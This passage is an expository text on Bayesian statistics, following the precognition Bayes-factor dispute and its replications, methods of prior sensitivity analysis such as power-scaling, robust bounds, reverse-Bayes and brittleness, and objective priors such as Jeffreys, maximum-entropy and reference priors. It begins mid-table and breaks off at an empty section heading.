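| 3 | 0.014 | 5.35 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 1.76 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 2.74 | 0.88 |
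| 6 | 0.018 | 3.78 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.058 | 1.62 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 10.12 | 5.88 |
| All nine multiplied | | 13,669 | 0.632 |

If the two hypotheses start at even odds, the null hypothesis ends with a probability of 0.00007 under the knowledge-based prior and 0.61 under the Cauchy prior. Wagenmakers and colleagues had not published a combined factor. Bem and colleagues calculated the 0.632 by merging the two tests from Experiment 6 and then multiplying the separate Cauchy factors.

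The two priors give combined factors that differ by more than 20,000 times, but their factors for any one experiment differ only modestly. At an effect of 0.22, the knowledge-based curve is about 3.3 times as high as the Cauchy curve, and most of the separate factors differ by about that much. Multiplying the factors from nine experiments raises a difference of about three to the ninth power, which is roughly 20,000.

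Wagenmakers and colleagues said that their conclusion held for a wide range of other priors. Bem and colleagues objected that this robustness check covered only wide Cauchy curves. When they tried a Cauchy curve with 90 per cent of its probability on effects below 0.5, the combined Bayes factor was 1,964 in favour of precognition. Checking many priors does little to show that a conclusion is robust if they all share the feature that critics dispute.

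Bem and colleagues had the better argument about the size of the effect. Even a believer in precognition would not have expected effects above 0.8 in a laboratory guessing task. But they chose their prior after they knew the results and a rival analysis had contradicted them. They could cite earlier research in its support, but readers could not know what prior they would have chosen beforehand. The default prior was at least not designed for Bem's data, though Replication Index's *Why Psychologists Should Not Change The Way They Analyze Their Data* notes that its scale has since changed from 1 to 0.707.

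### The problem with multiplying the factors

Multiplying the nine factors makes sense only if each experiment has its own, unrelated effect size. Bem and colleagues stated this assumption. If the experiments share one effect size, the analyst should instead use each result to update the prior on effect size before analyzing the next.

In the blood-pressure example, if nine trials of 100 patients each find an average fall of 2.5 mmHg, a prior standard deviation of 100 mmHg makes each trial favour no effect by 4.4 to 1. Multiplying the nine factors gives about 610,000 to 1 for no effect, but pooling the same 900 patients under the same prior gives 5.5 billion to 1 for an effect. The results differ because multiplication applies the penalty for a wide prior nine times, although the analyst was that uncertain about the effect size only before the first trial.

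The psychologists Jeff Rouder and Richard Morey made this criticism in 2011 and developed a method for combining experiments that share an effect. They analysed different kinds of picture separately and left out three experiments they found hard to interpret. The evidence was slight for erotic and neutral pictures, but the Bayes factor for other emotional pictures was about 40 in favour of precognition. They did not think this was enough to persuade a suitably sceptical reader. Replication Index later applied their method to all ten tests and got a factor of more than ten million in favour of an effect. Multiplying the separate Bayes factors and using a wide prior therefore both contributed a great deal to the unfavourable result of 0.632.

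*Statistician's ESP prediction comes true!*, from the University of Cambridge website Understanding Uncertainty, said the three groups reached different answers from the same data because they had different prior beliefs. Prior beliefs are only part of the explanation, since Rouder and Morey also used fewer experiments and combined them differently.

Wagenmakers and colleagues wrote a further reply but never submitted it to a journal. Wagenmakers later released it through the blog post *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* and maintained that the original arguments, including the robustness check, still held.

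### What later experiments found

No choice of prior could show whether Bem's original experiments were sound. Every Bayes factor in the dispute was calculated from his data as reported, so a large one could result from selective analysis as easily as from precognition. Repeating the experiments was a better test.

Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, ran three preregistered replications of one of the memory experiments. None found the effect in a combined 150 participants (p = 0.83). Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting the Past*, repeated Experiments 8 and 9 with 3,289 people and also found no effect, although Experiment 9 had produced the strongest evidence for precognition under both priors. Across all replications of these two experiments, the average effect was 0.04, which was not significantly different from zero.

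Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues replied with *Feeling the future* (2016), an analysis of 90 experiments from 33 laboratories. They estimated an average effect of 0.14 for the procedure of Experiment 1. But pooling studies does not remove a bias they share.

In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) tried to settle the matter by repeating Experiment 1 with a design that a panel of 15 supporters and 14 opponents of the psychic interpretation had agreed on beforehand. The researchers fixed three priors in advance: a flat one, one based on Bem's original result, and the knowledge-based prior of Bem, Utts and Johnson, converted to a success rate. They would draw a conclusion only if all three Bayes factors and a conventional analysis supported it.

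In 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, participants guessed correctly 49.89 per cent of the time. All three Bayes factors favoured chance by more than 25 to 1. The choice of prior still affected their size, because the knowledge-based prior is about three times as high as the flat one near a success rate of one half, but it no longer affected the verdict. The study could have missed a very small effect. In simulations with a true success rate of 50.2 per cent, it wrongly found strong support for chance more than half the time.

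A larger project produced a real-life example of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three online studies with 26,483 participants in total. The first did not find Bem's effect, but participants seemed to guess slightly worse than chance. The second tested this with 127,000 trials and found a success rate of 49.65 per cent, with a p-value of 0.013.

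That is again about 2.5 standard errors from chance, but with over a thousand times as many observations as in the blood-pressure trial. If the knowledge-based prior allows for effects in both directions, r is about 8,500 and the result favours chance by about 4 to 1. In the third study, with 217,800 trials, the success rate was 50.07 per cent (p = 0.496). Walleczek and colleagues concluded that the significant result in the second study was more plausibly a false positive than a psychic effect.

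## Sensitivity analysis: varying the prior and reporting what changes

A Bayesian accused of loading the dice can repeat the analysis with other priors and report how much the conclusion changes. If every prior a reasonable person might hold leads to much the same conclusion, the analyst's reasons for picking one hardly matter. Statisticians have several methods for this, which differ mainly in who chooses the alternative priors and how many there are.

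### Trying a list or grid of priors

The plainest method is to choose a few alternatives and run the analysis again with each. In the trial where 14 of 20 patients recovered, five beta priors give these results:

| Prior | Prior mean | Effective sample size | Posterior probability that p is above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 | 10 | 0.93 |
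| Beta(3, 7) | 0.30 | 10 | 0.77 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | 10 | 0.50 |

An analyst who tried only the priors centred on one half would report a range of 0.93 to 0.96 and call the conclusion robust. Beta(3, 7) and Beta(1, 9) carry no more weight than Beta(5, 5), but their lower means are enough to make the conclusion doubtful.

Software can test many more combinations. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes a package for the statistical language R that varies both parameters of a prior over a grid. Penn demonstrates it on an invented cancer trial in which 18 of 40 patients responded to a drug and the response rate to beat was 30 per cent. Two imaginary experts supplied priors with means of 0.30 and 0.42, which Penn averaged with equal weights. Across a grid of beta priors around this average, the posterior mean ranged from 0.33 to 0.52, and the probability that the response rate exceeds 30 per cent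 from 0.71 to 1.

Penn concludes that the result does not depend on the details of the prior, because the posterior mean stayed above 30 per cent throughout. But whether the conclusion changes with the prior also depends on the rule for reaching it. If the sponsor had to show a probability of at least 0.95, it would pass under the experts' averaged prior, at about 0.97, but fail under the least favourable prior in the grid, at 0.71. It would pass under every prior only if the threshold were 0.71 or lower, so the analyst needs to state the rule before looking at the grid.

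### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

The analyst can pick priors that represent recognisable opinions instead of using a grid. In 1994, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommended this for clinical trials. A sceptical prior is centred on no effect and gives large effects little probability, while an enthusiastic prior is centred on a worthwhile benefit.

*Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* explains how these priors help researchers decide whether to stop a trial early. If the treatment seems to work, they use a sceptical prior, and if it seems useless, they use an enthusiastic one. In both cases they stop only if the data are strong enough to persuade someone who started with the opposite opinion.

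The EOLIA trial shows how this works with real data. It tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood, in 249 patients with very severe lung failure. After 60 days, 35 per cent of those assigned to early ECMO had died, compared with 46 per cent of the control group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and doctors disagreed about how to interpret the result.

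Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, reanalysed the trial with a range of priors on the relative risk (the risk of death with early ECMO divided by the risk without it). They expressed the strength of each prior as the size of an earlier trial that would provide the same information.

| Prior | Centred on a relative risk of | Equivalent earlier trial | Posterior probability of any benefit | Posterior probability of a relative risk below 0.67 |
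|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally informative | 1.00 | almost none | 96% | 18% |
| Strongly enthusiastic | 0.67 | 100 patients | 99% | 22% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 0.78 | 264 patients | 99% | 8% |
| Sceptical | 1.00 | 100 patients | 93% | 5% |
| Strongly sceptical | 1.00 | 264 patients | 88% | 0% |
| Derived from three earlier studies | – | – | 99% | 48% |

The probability that early ECMO saves any lives barely depends on the prior, but the probability of a relative risk below 0.67, the effect that the trial was designed to detect, ranges from 0 to 48 per cent across the priors. A summary that reports only the first probability would therefore mislead a doctor who needs a large benefit to justify the cost and risks of ECMO.

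Goligher and colleagues planned the reanalysis after the trial's results were public, so they could no longer ask doctors for prior opinions that the results hadn't influenced. A health technology assessment, *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, objects to this. It also calls every prior except the minimally informative one "highly flexible" and suggests that such priors could account for the apparent benefit. But the minimally informative prior already gives a 96 per cent probability of benefit, so the other priors can't account for much of it.

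A better complaint is that none of the priors Goligher and colleagues named is centred on harm. When the data favour the treatment, a prior centred on no effect can pull the probability of benefit towards 50 per cent but never below it. They treated their most sceptical prior as the limit of reasonable scepticism because nobody had published an ECMO trial of 264 patients in the current era. On a normal approximation, a doctor with an equally firm prior who expected ECMO to raise mortality by a tenth would end with a probability of benefit of roughly 75 per cent. Perhaps no informed doctor expected that, but the reported range of 88 to 99 per cent depends on assuming that none did.

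### Strengthening and weakening the prior

Complicated models can have dozens of priors, and rerunning the model for every combination takes a long time. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, offer a quicker test, which works as follows:

1. Fit the model once and draw a large sample of parameter values from the posterior.
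2. Raise the prior to a power α close to 1. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. A normal prior keeps its centre, and its standard deviation is divided by the square root of α.
3. Reweight each sampled value θ by prior(θ)^(α−1). The weighted sample then approximates the posterior that the altered prior would have produced, without a second fit.
4. Measure how far the posterior has moved. By default, the test raises a warning when the measure reaches 0.05. For a normal posterior this corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.
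5. Do the same with the likelihood, which is like having more or fewer observations.

If strengthening the prior and strengthening the data both move the posterior, the prior and the data probably conflict. If the posterior responds to the prior but hardly to the data, the data are weak relative to the prior.

The Beta(10, 18) prior, rigged so that 14 recoveries out of 20 give a posterior mean of exactly 0.50, shows the pattern of conflict between prior and data. Doubling the power of the prior lowers the posterior mean to 0.45, and doubling the power of the likelihood raises it to 0.56. The test also helps with Beta(140, 60), a prior that exaggerates what the data already suggest and that Box's tail probability cannot detect. The posterior mean stays at 0.70. Doubling the power of the prior cuts the posterior standard deviation from 0.031 to 0.022, but doubling the power of the likelihood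 cuts it only to 0.030, so most of the apparent precision comes from the prior.

Kallioinen and colleagues were concerned with honest mistakes. In one example, they predicted body fat from thirteen measurements, such as age, weight and wrist circumference, and gave every coefficient the same normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. The results looked reasonable, but the test flagged the wrist coefficient. Wrist circumference varies much less than abdomen circumference (a variance of 0.83 against 102.65), so a plausible wrist coefficient is larger, and the prior had pulled it towards zero. After they rescaled the priors to suit each measurement, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the warning disappeared.

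They caution against adjusting priors repeatedly until no warnings remain, because doing so fits the prior to the data. They changed the body-fat priors because nobody had meant them to be informative. If the priors had expressed real knowledge, changing them might have been wrong.

The test can also miss some problems. Scaling makes a prior narrower or wider but doesn't shift it, so the test doesn't cover a rival who would centre the prior elsewhere. A flat prior stays flat at any power, so it never triggers a warning. A stable posterior also doesn't imply a stable Bayes factor. In the blood-pressure example, doubling the power of the prior with a standard deviation of 100 mmHg leaves the estimated effect almost unchanged but lowers the Bayes factor for no effect from 4.4 to 3.1.

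### Bounds over a whole set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the list of alternatives with a set of infinitely many priors and finds the lowest and highest posterior probability that any of them gives. A common choice is the ε-contamination set. The analyst starts from a base prior π₀ but concedes that a share ε of it might be wrong in any way whatever:

π = (1 − ε) π₀ + ε q

where q can be any probability distribution. The bounds on the posterior probability of a claim then have exact formulas:

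lowest = (1 − ε) m P / [(1 − ε) m + ε L_false]

highest = [(1 − ε) m P + ε L_true] / [(1 − ε) m + ε L_true]

Here m is the probability of the observed data under the base prior, and P is the posterior probability of the claim under that prior. L_false is the highest likelihood among parameter values that make the claim false, and L_true is the highest among those that make it true. The formulas work because the q that lowers the posterior most puts all its weight on the value that attains L_false, and the q that raises it most puts all its weight on the value that attains L_true.

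Take 14 recoveries out of 20, a flat base prior, ε = 0.10 and the claim that the recovery rate is above one half. The flat prior gives the data a probability of 1/21, so m is 0.0476, and P is 0.961. Among recovery rates that contradict the claim, one half explains the data best, with a likelihood of 0.037. Among those that agree with it, 0.70 does best, with a likelihood of 0.192. So

lowest = 0.9 × 0.0476 × 0.961 / (0.9 × 0.0476 + 0.1 × 0.037) = 0.88

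highest = (0.9 × 0.0476 × 0.961 + 0.1 × 0.192) / (0.9 × 0.0476 + 0.1 × 0.192) = 0.97

If a prior gives nine tenths of its weight to the flat prior, the posterior probability must therefore lie between 0.88 and 0.97, however the remaining tenth is distributed. Testing a list of priors one by one cannot guarantee such a range. If 140 of 200 patients had recovered, both bounds would exceed 0.999.

The guarantee depends on ε, however, and there is no obvious way to set it. With ε = 0.50, the range for the 20-patient trial widens to between 0.54 and 0.99. With ε = 1, the set contains every possible prior and the range is 0 to 1, as it was before the trial, because some priors put all their weight on one recovery rate and no data can change them. Excluding these dogmatic priors doesn't help. The set of all beta priors contains none of them, but it includes priors equivalent to any number of imaginary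 patients, so its range is still 0 to 1 after a trial of any size. The analyst therefore has to rule out some other priors in advance to learn anything from the trial.

### Reporting the prior that a sceptic would need

Reverse-Bayes analysis leaves that judgement to the reader. The analyst calculates how sceptical a person must have been beforehand to remain unconvinced by the data, and the reader decides whether such scepticism is reasonable. Robert Matthews developed this form of the method in 2001. For an effect whose 95 per cent interval runs from L to U and excludes zero, it assumes a normal prior centred on zero and narrows it until the posterior interval just touches zero. That prior has 95 per cent of its probability between −S and S, where

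S = (U − L)² / (4√(UL))

Held and colleagues apply the formula to the RECOVERY trial of corticosteroids for COVID-19. The logarithm of the odds ratio for death was −0.53, with an interval from −0.82 to −0.25, so S is 0.18. Converted back to odds ratios, the sceptic's prior runs from 0.84 to 1.19. To remain unconvinced, a reader must have thought it unlikely that corticosteroids reduce the odds of death by more than about 16 per cent. This prior carries as much information as a trial with 1,038 patients and 389 deaths in each group, which is about twice as many patients in total as RECOVERY contributed to their analysis.

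The method also works on results that are not significant, by finding the prior an advocate would need to find them convincing. In the smaller REMAP-CAP trial of the same treatment, the interval included the value for no effect. Held and colleagues calculate that an advocate could find the result convincing with prior evidence that the reduction in the odds of death lies anywhere between 0 and 85 per cent. A range this wide means the trial did little to constrain anyone's opinion.

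This answers the charge of rigging better than a list of priors does, because the analyst has no alternatives to select. But it still fixes the shape and centre of the sceptic's prior, and a reader who expected harm would need less conviction to reject the result. Bayes factors add a complication because two different priors can reduce the evidence for an effect in RECOVERY to 10 to 1. One is narrow, with odds ratios between 0.80 and 1.24. The other has a variance 8,190 times that of the estimate and weakens the evidence only because very wide priors favour the null hypothesis. Held and colleagues set it aside because it represents ignorance rather than scepticism.

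Readers also need outside knowledge to judge whether the required scepticism is reasonable, and for a new effect they may have none. Matthews suggested believing such a finding if the estimate lies outside the sceptic's interval, which requires a p-value of at most 0.013. Held's stricter version lowers the limit to about 0.0056. However, both rules depend only on the p-value, so they amount to a tougher significance threshold and don't help readers judge which prior opinions are sensible.

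### Who chooses the alternatives

Except in reverse-Bayes analysis, the analyst accused of choosing a convenient prior also chooses the alternatives, and can leave out the ones critics would propose, as happened in the precognition dispute. The analyst can also run many sensitivity checks and publish only the reassuring ones. Kallioinen and colleagues note that empirical studies using Bayesian methods seldom report any checks.

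Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, want researchers to report the full range of results that reasonable colleagues could have obtained through different analysis choices. They call this range a hacking interval, although they have honest researchers in mind. They considered using robust Bayesian methods to find it but decided against them, because researchers would need priors, or sets of priors, over all the possible modelling decisions and rarely have the information to choose those. They also feared that a Bayesian version would give researchers more room to influence the result.

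Their own interval doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which choices are reasonable. But a community can argue about a published list of permitted choices before anyone sees the data, and apply the same list to every study.

### When learning widens the range

Evidence can move the priors in a set further apart. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, give an example with two people, an uncertain event G and a coin toss. One person gives G a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. Both think that the coin is fair and that the toss has nothing to do with G.

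G and the coin "match" if G is true and the coin lands heads, or if G is false and it lands tails. Both people give a match a probability of one half, because the coin is fair. Then they see the coin land heads. G and the coin now match only if G is true, so one person gives a match 0.1 and the other 0.9. If the coin had landed tails, the first would have given it 0.9 and the second 0.1.

The range therefore widens from a single value to 0.1–0.9 whichever way the coin lands. Philosophers call this dilation. A set of priors dilates for a claim when every possible outcome of an observation lowers the set's lowest probability for that claim and raises its highest.

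Some philosophers, including Roger White, see dilation as a reason not to represent one person's opinion by a set of probabilities, because it is strange to know in advance that a coin toss will make you less certain however it turns out. The example is less puzzling when the probabilities belong to two people. They disagreed about G all along, but the disagreement didn't show because the fair coin made everyone's answer one half.

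Sensitivity analysis looks more like the case of two people, since the set of priors stands for the opinions that different readers might hold. On that reading, the example shows that agreement before the data arrive doesn't prove that the prior is harmless. It also shows that dilation can occur when people disagree about the likelihoods. For the person who thinks G likely, heads is nine times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, while for the other person it is one ninth as probable. In Savage's urn example, everyone agreed on the likelihoods, so a red ball raised everyone's probability for the mostly red urn and dilation was impossible. Dilation is a danger when the prior also affects how much the data support the claim, as it does with vague hypotheses such as "the treatment has some effect".

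### The brittleness theorems

Analysts can also be wrong about the likelihood, so a thorough sensitivity analysis would vary it along with the prior. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) proved that for continuous measurements, varying both can make the range of posterior results as wide as possible.

One theorem applies to an ordinary model and prior when every probability distribution in the model can be replaced by another within some small distance. The distance can be total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The theorem's main condition is that, as the window around a possible measurement shrinks, the highest probability that any distribution in the model gives to any such window shrinks to zero. Normal distributions with a fixed standard deviation meet this condition.

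For any permitted distance, however small, sufficiently precise measurements make the range of posterior estimates at least as wide as the range of values possible under the original prior. This holds for any quantity of interest and any number of observations.

Their simplest example shows how this happens. An analyst has one observation, 0.5, from an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 and wants to estimate the distribution's mean. Model A is a smooth family of distributions indexed by a number θ between 0 and 1, and larger values of θ push the distribution towards 1. Model B is identical except in a very narrow gap around 0.5, where observations are almost impossible unless θ is at least 0.999. With a flat prior on θ, both models give an estimate of about 0.5 before the observation. Afterwards, model A still gives 0.5, but model B gives almost 1 because only the highest values of θ could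 plausibly have produced an observation inside the gap. The narrower the gap, the closer the two models are in total variation.

A second theorem covers priors that the analyst has only partly specified. Suppose the analyst sets prior probabilities for a finite number of features of the unknown distribution, such as its mean and variance, and leaves everything else open. The theorem requires that, among distributions with given features, some make at least one of the observations as improbable as one likes. It also requires a positive prior probability of features that permit a distribution under which all the observations are possible and the quantity of interest is close to its highest possible value, and likewise for its lowest. Under these conditions, the posterior estimate can be anything from the lowest possible value to the highest.

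Readers may object that nobody would use a model with a gap exactly where the observation fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in a robust Bayesian analysis always depends on the data, so anyone who rejects their result on these grounds should reject the whole method. That is a fair reply about worst-case bounds, but the result is less worrying for readers of a particular study. An analyst would have to see the data before knowing where to put the gap, and the gap would be visible in the published model. Model B also makes the observation nearly a million times less probable than model A does, so comparing prior predictive probabilities would expose model B.

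They also anticipated this objection, and tested what happens when every distribution in the set must assign the data a similar probability. In their example, the analyst wants the probability that a measurement exceeds 0.75, and the highest estimate before seeing the data is 0.5. If all the distributions must assign the data exactly the same probability, the highest estimate stays at 0.5, but the analyst can't learn anything from the data. For sufficiently precise data, the highest estimate rises to 0.8 if the probabilities may range from half to twice a reference value, and to 0.99 if they may differ from it by a factor of up to ten. A tolerance applied to each observation separately compounds, so a factor of 1.1 per observation gives a highest estimate of 0.98 after twenty observations.

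They conclude that learning and robustness conflict. Bayesian learning favours the distributions that made the data more probable, and a set of distributions that allows differences in how probable they make the data also allows misleading differences.

The theorems don't undermine a trial that counts recoveries, because Bayesian inference remains robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, add that it is robust over sets of priors that vary in only a finite number of ways, such as a grid of beta priors. Inference becomes brittle when an analyst fixes finitely many features and leaves infinitely many free.

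Brittleness can also require extremely precise measurements. For a single observation between 0 and 1, Owhadi and colleagues give a formula for how high the estimated mean can go. If the analyst has fixed a flat prior on the mean alone, the formula guarantees an upper bound of at least 0.9 once the measurement is accurate to about one part in a million. If the analyst has also fixed the prior on the second moment (the average square), the same guarantee requires accuracy of about four parts in a hundred billion. Brittleness might begin at lower precision, since the formula gives only a sufficient condition. Rounding the data and using coarser models both reduce brittleness, and Owhadi and colleagues suggest using coarser models.

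The problem isn't peculiar to Bayesians, either. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) remarks that brittleness doesn't seem to come mainly from the Bayesian method. The theorems therefore give critics little reason to think that a typical published posterior is rigged. But they show that an analyst can't establish robustness by allowing every model that is close in total variation, because two models can be very close by that measure and still lead to completely different conclusions from the same data.

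### Choosing within the range

Even a well-designed sensitivity analysis produces a range, and someone still has to make a decision. Goligher and colleagues advise readers to find the prior closest to their own opinion of ECMO and use the corresponding posterior. This works for a doctor who has an opinion, but a doctor without one learns only that the probability of the large benefit is between 0 and 48 per cent, and the table gives no reason to prefer either end of that range.

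Averaging priors doesn't avoid the choice, because a weighted average of priors is itself a prior, and the weights also have to be chosen. Penn's equal weights for the two experts, for example, were based on their comparable seniority. A reason to prefer one prior has to come from evidence about the subject. For ECMO, the figure of 48 per cent comes from giving three earlier studies full weight, although two of them were not randomised. Whether to believe it depends on how good those studies were.

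## Priors fixed by a rule: Jeffreys, reference and maximum-entropy priors

Objective Bayesians look for a rule that would produce a single prior from the statistical model or from a list of known facts. If everyone who applies the rule gets the same prior, nobody can choose one to get the conclusion they want. That would deal with deliberate rigging and unconscious adjustment, but the prior would still be arbitrary unless there were a good reason to use that rule rather than another.

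### The principle of indifference

The oldest rule gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. It works well for the faces of a die. Laplace extended it to continuous quantities in 1812 by using a flat prior. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) says this approach dominated statistical practice for over a hundred years.

A continuous quantity can be measured on many scales, and a prior that is flat on one scale may not be flat on another. For example, physicists can describe an unstable particle by its average lifetime or by its decay rate, which is one divided by the lifetime. Suppose the lifetime is between 1 and 4 seconds, so the decay rate is between 0.25 and 1 per second. A flat prior on the lifetime gives a probability of one third that the lifetime is below 2 seconds, while a flat prior on the decay rate gives two thirds.

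A prior that is flat on a quantity is not flat on its square. If p is the recovery rate on a treatment, then p² is the chance that two patients both recover. A flat prior on p gives a probability of one half that p is below one half, while a flat prior on p² gives one quarter. Someone who knows nothing about p presumably knows nothing about p² either, so ignorance is no reason to prefer one prior over the other.

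Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, points out that every continuous prior is flat on some scale. The loaded prior Beta(1, 9), which turned 14 recoveries out of 20 into an estimate of exactly one half, is flat in 1 − (1 − p)^9, the chance that at least one of nine patients recovers. An analyst could therefore present it as having no opinion about whether a group of nine would include a recovery. Requiring indifference restricts the choice of prior only if something else determines the scale.

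### The Jeffreys prior

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed letting the statistical model determine it. The rule uses the Fisher information, which measures how much an observation is expected to reveal about a parameter at each of its possible values. It is the expected value of minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood. For a recovery rate, the derivation is short:

1. Let x be 1 if a patient recovers and 0 if not. The log-likelihood for one patient is x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p).
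2. Differentiating twice with respect to p gives −x/p² − (1 − x)/(1 − p)².
3. The average value of x is p. Changing the sign and averaging gives I(p) = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/[p(1 − p)].
4. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of this, p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2).

The Jeffreys prior for a binomial proportion is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which has an effective sample size of one patient. Its density is lowest at one half and rises towards 0 and 1.

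Because of the square root, the rule does not depend on how the parameter is expressed. If an analyst replaces p by some function of it, φ, the chain rule multiplies the Fisher information by (dp/dφ)² and its square root by |dp/dφ|. Any probability density changes by this same factor under the change of variable. Two analysts who apply the rule, one to p and the other to p², therefore get different formulas but assign the same probability to every event.

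The Jeffreys prior for a proportion p is flat on the scale φ = arcsin √p. A trial of n patients estimates φ about equally precisely whatever its true value, with a variance of about 1/(4n).

The Jeffreys prior also performs well on a test that does not depend on anyone's beliefs, which is how often its intervals miss the true value. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, describes a psychiatrist, Mossman, who wanted an interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. The prevalence and the test's error rates were known only from samples. Berger's method gave each of the three proportions a Jeffreys prior, drew 10,000 sets of values from the posteriors and calculated the probability for each set. In simulations with samples of 20, the resulting 95 per cent intervals missed the true value between 4.7 and 5.6 per cent of the time, close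 to the intended 5 per cent. The best of three conventional methods missed it between 3.7 and 5.3 per cent of the time. Another missed it 0.2 per cent of the time in one setting and 4.4 per cent in another.

### Maximum entropy

Analysts often know something about a quantity before they see the data. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed choosing the most spread-out distribution that agrees with the known facts, and measuring spread by entropy:

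H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If an analyst knows only that a die has six faces, maximizing entropy gives each face a probability of one sixth. If the analyst also knows that the average throw is 4.5, rather than the 3.5 expected from a fair die, maximizing entropy makes each face's probability a fixed multiple, about 1.45, of the one before. From one to six, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35. Any analyst who applies this rule to the same information gets the same probabilities.

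For continuous quantities, however, entropy depends on the scale used to measure them. The analyst therefore has to choose a baseline distribution first, and if there is no other information, the method returns that baseline. Jaynes used the symmetries of a problem to choose the baseline, but not every problem has enough symmetry to determine one.

An analyst can also load the dice by choosing the facts that go into a maximum-entropy prior, because the method doesn't test whether those facts are well supported. For example, with a flat baseline, Beta(1, 9) is the maximum-entropy prior when the only stated fact is that log(1 − p) averages −1/9. Few readers would accept such an odd "fact" without evidence. A claim such as "the recovery rate is about 0.25 on average" sounds more ordinary, but it needs evidence too.

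### Reference priors

The Spanish statistician José Bernardo proposed a different rule in 1979: choose the prior from which the data are expected to teach the most. For a prior q(θ) and data x, the expected information is

I = ∫∫ p(x | θ) q(θ) log[p(θ | x) / q(θ)] dx dθ

The integrals average the log ratio of posterior to prior over the parameter values and data that the prior makes probable. A narrow prior has a low score because an analyst who is already nearly certain expects to learn little.

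Maximising expected information for the actual experiment can give absurd answers. With a single patient, the expected information is 0.28 bits under a flat prior on the recovery rate and 0.44 bits under the Jeffreys prior. The maximum is 1 bit, under a prior that puts half its weight on a recovery rate of 0 and half on 1. One patient's outcome would then determine the recovery rate, but only because the prior had excluded every rate in between.

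Bernardo avoided this by imagining unlimited repetitions of the experiment and choosing the prior that maximizes the information expected from the data in the limit. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, made the definition rigorous and proved that the result does not depend on the scale. For most models with one continuous unknown, the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior. Two different lines of reasoning therefore lead to Beta(1/2, 1/2) for a recovery rate, which together support it better than either would alone.

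Neither prior represents ignorance. Cousins quotes Bernardo as saying that "any prior reflects some form of knowledge". A reference prior aims only to let the data dominate the posterior.

### Small samples and stopping rules

For a recovery rate, the rules usually come close to agreeing. The differences appear when recoveries are rare:

| Recoveries among 20 patients | Posterior mean, flat prior | Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior, 20 patients planned | Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior, trial planned to end at that number of recoveries |
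|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.024 | – |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.071 | 0.049 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

With 14 recoveries, switching rules changes the estimate by about 0.01, whereas the Beta(1, 9) prior moved it from 0.68 to 0.50. In a problem this simple, analysts restricted to the standard rules would have almost no room to rig the result.

With no recoveries, the flat prior gives an estimate almost twice that of the Jeffreys prior. The difference would matter if the event were a serious side effect. After twenty patients without one, the probability that the true rate exceeds 5 per cent is 0.34 under the flat prior and 0.15 under the Jeffreys prior. A regulator who required this probability to be below 0.20 would approve the drug only under the Jeffreys prior.

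The last column of the table reflects the fact that the Fisher information averages over data that might have occurred, and so depends on the design. If doctors plan to continue until the r-th recovery, the number of patients is no longer fixed. The information becomes r/[p²(1 − p)], and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to p^(−1) × (1 − p)^(−1/2). One recovery among twenty patients then gives an estimate of 0.049 instead of 0.071, although the patients' outcomes and the shape of the likelihood are the same in both designs.

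This breaks the likelihood principle, which holds that data with proportional likelihoods should support the same conclusions. Many Bayesians consider following this principle an advantage over conventional statistics. Berger accepts the violation for the sake of objectivity and calls its practical effects "extremely minor". Kadane (2006), in *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, asks what analysis supports that claim. The table supports Berger for 14 recoveries, but for one recovery the estimate falls by almost a third.

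The measuring equipment can matter in the same way. In an example from Cousins, one detector measures a particle's mass m with a fixed normal error, so the Jeffreys prior is flat in m. Another measures m² with a fixed normal error, so the prior is proportional to m. The priors differ even though physicists knew the same things about the particle beforehand. This dependence on the detector is reasonable if the prior is a device for reporting what an experiment found, but it makes little sense if the prior is an opinion about the particle.

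### Models with many unknowns

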